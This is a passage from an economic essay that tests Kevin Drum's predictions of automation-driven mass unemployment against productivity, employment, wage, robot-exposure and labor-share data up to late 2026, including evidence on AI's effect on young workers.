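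Other critics distrust the statistics themselves. EconoSpeak's *Dean Baker is Clueless On Productivity Growth* (2017) relies on Harry Magdoff, a pioneer of productivity measurement in the 1930s. He and Paul Sweezy later argued that no "true" measure existed. The hourly output of a nurse or a firefighter is hard to measure because changes in the quality of a service are mixed up with changes in the quantity. This is a fair point about the level of productivity, but it could explain the slowdown only if the errors grew worse after 2005.

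A day earlier, EconoSpeak (2017) had used a reader's example of a pizza shop whose owner buys equipment that can make twice as many pizzas an hour. If customers have less money and the dining room is empty, measured productivity falls even though the equipment is better. Weak demand can hide a technical improvement in this way, but it hides job losses less easily, because sales per hour of work would rise again if the owner laid off the idle cooks.

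Syverson describes a measurement error that does change over time. To use a new technology well, companies have to retrain people and redesign how they work. Statisticians count the cost of this effort but not the know-how it creates, so they understate productivity at first. Later, when the know-how helps produce ordinary goods and services, they overstate productivity growth. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that the understatement could last well over a decade.

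Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, compares the present with the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity boomed only after 1995. This history supports Drum's point that a technology's effects can arrive late, but it also supports Baker, because unemployment fell.

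### The rise since 2022

American productivity growth has picked up since Baker and Drum wrote about the slowdown. It averaged 2.2 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to official figures in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6 percent is an annualized rate for one quarter, and quarterly figures fluctuate. Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the full year, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

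Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the earlier average of 1.4 percent. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes him as reasoning that the government had revised payroll growth down by about 403,000 jobs while output remained strong, so fewer workers had produced that output than first estimated. Official estimates depended on the dates compared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 2.8 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Comparing whole years gave 2.2 percent, down from 3.0 percent in 2024, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*.

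Brynjolfsson has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by one of his co-authors, gives the terms. Given growth so far, Brynjolfsson would win if productivity grew about 1 percent a year for the rest of the period, but that would not show that AI was responsible.

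In mid-2026, Baker calculated that productivity growth had averaged only 1.1 percent over the latest three quarters, using his own guess for the most recent one. His estimate was too low, since the latest official figures imply about 1.6 percent for the same quarters. But growth is still far below the 4 to 5 percent that he thinks would indicate something like the rapid displacement people fear. The Congressional Budget Office forecasts 1.5 percent growth over the next decade. Baker also cites academic estimates that AI will add between 0.07 and 0.6 percentage points a year.

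In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Philip Luck attributes the pickup in productivity growth since 2022 to companies shedding workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021 in expectation of a rebound. He found that output had grown about as fast as before while employers added far fewer hours, which can look like machines replacing workers. But hours growth slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus labor. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude, predicted where it would slow. Luck's industry data on productivity end in 2024, so they can't rule out a later effect from AI.

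Syverson is a little more open to AI as a cause. He notes that the acceleration began in mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small, but thinks AI may have started to contribute since. Productivity picked up more in sectors that adopted more AI, though the relationship is weak enough to be chance. It becomes more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity sped up a lot with little use of AI, but Syverson admits that leaving out an inconvenient sector is "thin statistical ice".

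Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, were closer to Luck's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judged AI's effect on productivity small so far and thought the pickup probably reflected causes that predate generative AI. In November, Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that AI was beginning to raise productivity slightly, but that the signs were "debatable and not large".

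Ernie Tedeschi, another economist, thinks AI is probably behind much of the rise, but not because office workers are using it. Noahpinion's *something feels weird about this* reports that he found the biggest swing in manufacturing and connects it with the building of data centers full of valuable computers. That swing may not last, since manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If Tedeschi is right, AI has so far raised output per hour mainly because people are building data centers for it, and faster productivity growth is not in itself a sign that machines are taking over people's work.

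## What jobs, wages and labor's share of income show

Drum thought that true AI did not exist yet, but that older kinds of automation had been hurting American workers slightly since about 2000. He offered five economic trends as evidence in 2013 and went over them again in his 2017 essay for Mother Jones. Since 2000, he wrote,

- a smaller share of the population had jobs,
- middle-class wages had flattened,
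- companies had piled up more cash,
- companies had invested less in new products and factories, and
- labor's share of national income had fallen.

Drum did not think these trends proved much. In 2013 he wrote in Mother Jones that automation's effect was so small that it was "impossible to demonstrate its impact conclusively", and that each trend might have another cause. Automation just seemed to him the simplest explanation for all of them together. In 2017 he said only that they were "consistent with" job losses to "old-school automation".

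In 2013 the American economy was still weak after the recession of 2007 to 2009, which could explain low employment and flat wages even if machines played no part. To tell the two causes apart, Drum proposed watching whether the five trends would "rebound when the economy picks up". If they kept sliding, he argued, the country had already entered a new era. Birch (2013), in *When robots do the work*, copied the passage to a mailing list.

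### The economists' explanation

In the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens argued that wages had stagnated because policy had reduced workers' bargaining power. They said policymakers had tolerated high unemployment, exposed workers to foreign competition and weakened unions and labor standards.

Mishel and Bivens's best evidence was the timing. Automation has gone on for many decades, so it can explain a change in wages only if its pace changed at about the same time. Investment and productivity, which they used to track automation, grew quickly in the postwar and late-1990s booms, when wages did well, and more slowly from 1973 to 1995 and after 2002, when wages stagnated. The mix of occupations was also changing more slowly than before. In each decade from 1940 to 1980, 12 to 13 percent of all jobs shifted from shrinking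 occupations to growing ones. After 2000, the rate was about 6 percent a decade.

Both sides cited weak investment to support opposite conclusions. By the Institute's figures, the capital that businesses use grew by 5.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2002 but only 1.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2016. Growth in software investment dropped from 16 percent to 4 percent. A company can't replace its workers with machines unless it buys the machines, so Mishel and Bivens concluded that automation had slowed, and *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018) interprets weak investment the same way. Drum's reading needs an extra step, which is that workers who lose out to machines have less to spend, and companies that expect poor sales may hold on to their cash instead of building factories. That is possible, but then the immediate problem is weak demand, which the Institute was already blaming.

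Baker put more weight on trade. In the Washington Post, Bernstein and Baker (2019) wrote that the United States had about 17 million manufacturing jobs from 1970 to 2000, while factories kept automating. It then lost 3.4 million of them in seven years as imports from low-wage countries surged. They quoted the economist Susan Houseman, who could find no technology shock capable of eliminating 20 to 30 percent of manufacturing jobs within a decade.

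### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) provided the strongest evidence that machines had eliminated jobs. They studied industrial robots, which can weld, paint or assemble without a human operator and can be reprogrammed for other tasks. From 1993 to 2007, American companies added about one robot for every thousand workers. The car industry had 38 percent of all robots, so towns that made cars were far more exposed to them than towns of offices and shops.

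Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the country into commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, and calculated each zone's exposure to robots. In simplified form,

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry),

where the sum runs over 19 industries. If a tenth of a zone's workers were in an industry that added 20 robots per thousand workers, and the other industries added none, the zone's exposure would be 2. American companies might have bought robots because they were already in trouble, which would make robots look more harmful than they were. To avoid this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in European countries that had adopted them earlier.

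In "Robots and Jobs", Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that between 1990 and 2007 robots reduced the share of people with jobs in the average US commuting zone by 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. About six jobs were lost per robot. Some of the losses were in shops and local services, whose customers had less to spend. Employment and wages in the more exposed zones had not followed a different trend between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that an earlier decline explains the losses. Other machinery and information technology did not have the same harmful effect.

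The national loss should be smaller, because robots make goods cheaper for people in other zones and the profits raise incomes elsewhere. Using a model of trade between zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.42 percent. In the model, these compensating effects made up for nearly half of the local losses. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

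In an earlier version, a 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the national effect at 0.18 to 0.34 points. Mishel and Bivens thought the local estimates were good but objected that the national figure came from a simulation. It assumed full employment in both 1990 and 2007, and that supply and demand alone set wages. These are strong assumptions, but dropping them would not necessarily make the loss smaller. Mishel and Bivens acknowledged that robots might shift income to rich owners who save more of it, which would reduce spending and eliminate more jobs.

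Their point about size was more damaging to Drum. Even the highest estimate, 670,000 jobs over 17 years, comes to only about 40,000 jobs a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo thought trade with China had eliminated three times as many. A drop of 0.34 points in employment is also small beside the 4.1-point fall between 2000 and 2016 in the share of people aged 25 to 54 who had jobs. Robots therefore can't explain much of Drum's first trend. Still, the local results give reason to doubt that compensation works quickly, because places that lost jobs to robots had not made up for them by 2007.

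### Older automation and AI

Drum saw the effects of automation in five national trends, but when Surowiecki pointed to low productivity growth and plentiful jobs, Drum answered that AI was too new to affect either. This seems selective, but it is not strictly a contradiction, because he attributed the trends to older machines and expected them to accelerate as "automation evolves into AI".

But even with this distinction, the trends are not good evidence of technological unemployment. AI may have been too new to affect the productivity figures, but large-scale job losses to older automation should have shown up in them. Drum could reply, as he did in 2013, that the effect was only slight. But a slight effect could not have caused most of a four-point fall in employment, so something else was behind the trends.

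Drum's case would also have been stronger without these trends, because they fit badly with his main argument. That argument depended on AI being different from earlier machines, which had needed people to tend them. If ordinary automation had been lastingly reducing employment since 2000, mass unemployment could come without AI. If it had not, the trends were no guide to what AI would do.

### What happened to the five trends

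The economy picked up after 2013, and employment rebounded. The table compares official annual averages for 2013 and 2019 with figures for November 2026. The November figures come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), except the one in the last row, which comes from Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*.

| | 2013 | 2019 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 7.4% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
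| People aged 16 and over with jobs | 58.6% | 60.8% | 59.3% |
| People aged 25 to 54 with jobs | 75.9% | 80.0% | 80.7% |

The middle row appears to support Drum more strongly, but it includes retired people, and the population is getting older. The Dangerous Economist (2025), a blog, recommends the 25-to-54 figure for this reason. That figure fell to 69.6 percent in April 2020, during the pandemic, and was back above 80 percent by 2023. It remains about a percentage point below its 2000 peak, so only a small part of the decline Drum noticed has lasted.

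Wages also recovered for a while. Bernstein and Baker reported that in the four years to 2019, the median weekly wage rose by 1.5 percent a year after inflation, and pay near the bottom rose by 2.8 percent a year. In the latest figures, for November 2026, an hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier. Hourly wages had grown by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by about 3.7 percent, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026).

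Investment has reversed most clearly, because companies are spending heavily on AI. Jed Kolko, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said in a July 2026 EconoFact interview that this spending shows up plainly in the national statistics. The reversal complicates both sides' arguments. Drum had treated weak investment as a sign of automation, while Mishel and Bivens had said that a surge in automation would show up in investment, which has now risen. But employment has not fallen so far. Corporate cash was always the least informative of the five trends, because American companies had kept large sums abroad to defer taxes until Congress changed the law in 2017.

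Labor's share of income is the trend that has held up best for Drum. He wrote in 2013 that it had been steady at around 70 percent until a decade earlier and had then begun to fall. The blogger behind *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology* looked at the graph Drum had linked to and thought the decline began around 1970, long before the period in which Drum suspected automation. Whenever it began, it has continued. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated labor's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. (This is a narrower measure than Drum's, so nobody should compare the 53.8 with his 70.)

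Labor's share is what workers earn in an hour divided by the value of what they produce in an hour. It therefore changes by roughly

growth in hourly pay − growth in prices − growth in productivity.

With pay up 3 percent, prices up 3.7 percent and productivity up 2.1 percent, labor's share would fall by about 2.8 percent in a year, for example from 54 percent of output to 52.5. This estimate is rough because it leaves out benefits and uses consumer prices instead of the prices of everything businesses sell. A falling share is weak evidence of automation, because weak unions or a burst of inflation can hold pay below productivity just as machines can, and the share falls in this example without any job losses.

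### Drum's dated forecasts

Drum gave dates for the job losses he expected. In *Self-Driving Trucks Are a Canary in the Coal Mine*, published in Mother Jones after the 2016 election, he expected driverless trucks to enter full production within a few years and put millions of drivers out of work. He wrote that the wider "jobocalypse" was "still a decade away". His July 2017 Mother Jones post was titled *Mass Unemployment Will Start Around 2025*, but in the text he put the problem "about ten years away", which would mean 2027. In his October 2017 essay, he expected routine work, nearly half of all American jobs, to disappear by the mid-2030s, and nearly all normal jobs to be gone by about 2060.

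The forecast for 2025 was wrong. For the later date to be right, mass unemployment would have to start within about a year, from a rate of 4 percent. Drum himself had begun to push the date back, writing in a later post on Jabberwocking that the replacement of cashiers, truck drivers and other low-wage workers was "still a few years away from happening in volume".

He took his later dates largely from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The paper reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. On average, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. A smaller group, asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave a 50 percent chance within 122 years. Since an occupation is a bundle of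 tasks, the two answers should have been close, and the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

Drum mentioned the longer estimate but called it "hardly any solace". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up survey from late 2019, again estimated a 50 percent chance of human-level machines by 2060.

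A bigger problem is that the surveyed researchers were estimating when someone could build a machine to do a job, and Drum treated their answers as dates by which the jobs might be gone. Grace and colleagues reported expected dates of 2024 for translating languages and 2026 for writing high-school essays. AI models could do both on time, but mass unemployment did not follow. The surveyed researchers also expected machines to outdo people at driving trucks by 2027, working in retail by 2031 and performing surgery by 2053.

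Driving was expected to be automated first. By 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving roughly half a million rides a week. If a full-time taxi driver gives 70 rides a week, that is the work of about 7,000 drivers, while the United States has about 2 million truck drivers by Drum's count. Transportation and warehousing companies added 104,000 jobs between February and October 2026, most of them for couriers and messengers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Drum forecast that driving jobs could be fully automated during the 2020s, which leaves three more years.

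### Jobs and AI in late 2026

U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because people left the labor force, which Rainey reports shrank by 1 million over the year. These departures could in principle hide technological unemployment, since the official rate doesn't count people who have given up looking for work.

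Berger thinks that million is an illusion. Each January the government adjusts its survey to new population estimates but does not revise the earlier months, which creates a false drop. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labor force grew by 337,000. When the labor force grows that slowly, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady, so Berger regards an occasional month of job losses as normal. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, was more worried. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the slowdown with high interest rates and inflation. Berger's explanation fits the employment figures better than mass displacement does. If machines were driving people out of the labor force, the share of 25-to-54-year-olds with jobs should be falling, but it did not change in November.

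Companies blame AI for some layoffs, but their announcements are a poor measure of its effect on jobs. Executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the announcements leave out people whom companies chose not to hire because of AI.

A better way to look for AI's effect is to compare workers whose jobs it could affect with those whose jobs it could not. Kolko reviewed this research and said it mostly found no meaningful differences in employment or unemployment. But the comparisons are difficult, because researchers disagree about which occupations are exposed to AI, and the AI they studied is out of date by the time they publish.

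Young workers are the main exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to track employment by age and occupation after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, employment fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, even after allowing for changes affecting whole companies. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Scheid (2026) found a similar divide by age in the national figures. Young people had near-historic difficulty finding work, while employment among 25-to-54-year-olds reached 80.7 percent.

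That is roughly how displacement might begin, because a company can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone. But young people also suffer first when hiring slows for any other reason. Kolko noted that many of the effects researchers attribute to AI began before ChatGPT's release, and that exposed occupations differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, such as how well they suit remote work. The payroll study's comparisons within companies address some of these problems, but they can't rule out that employers had hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and then stopped.
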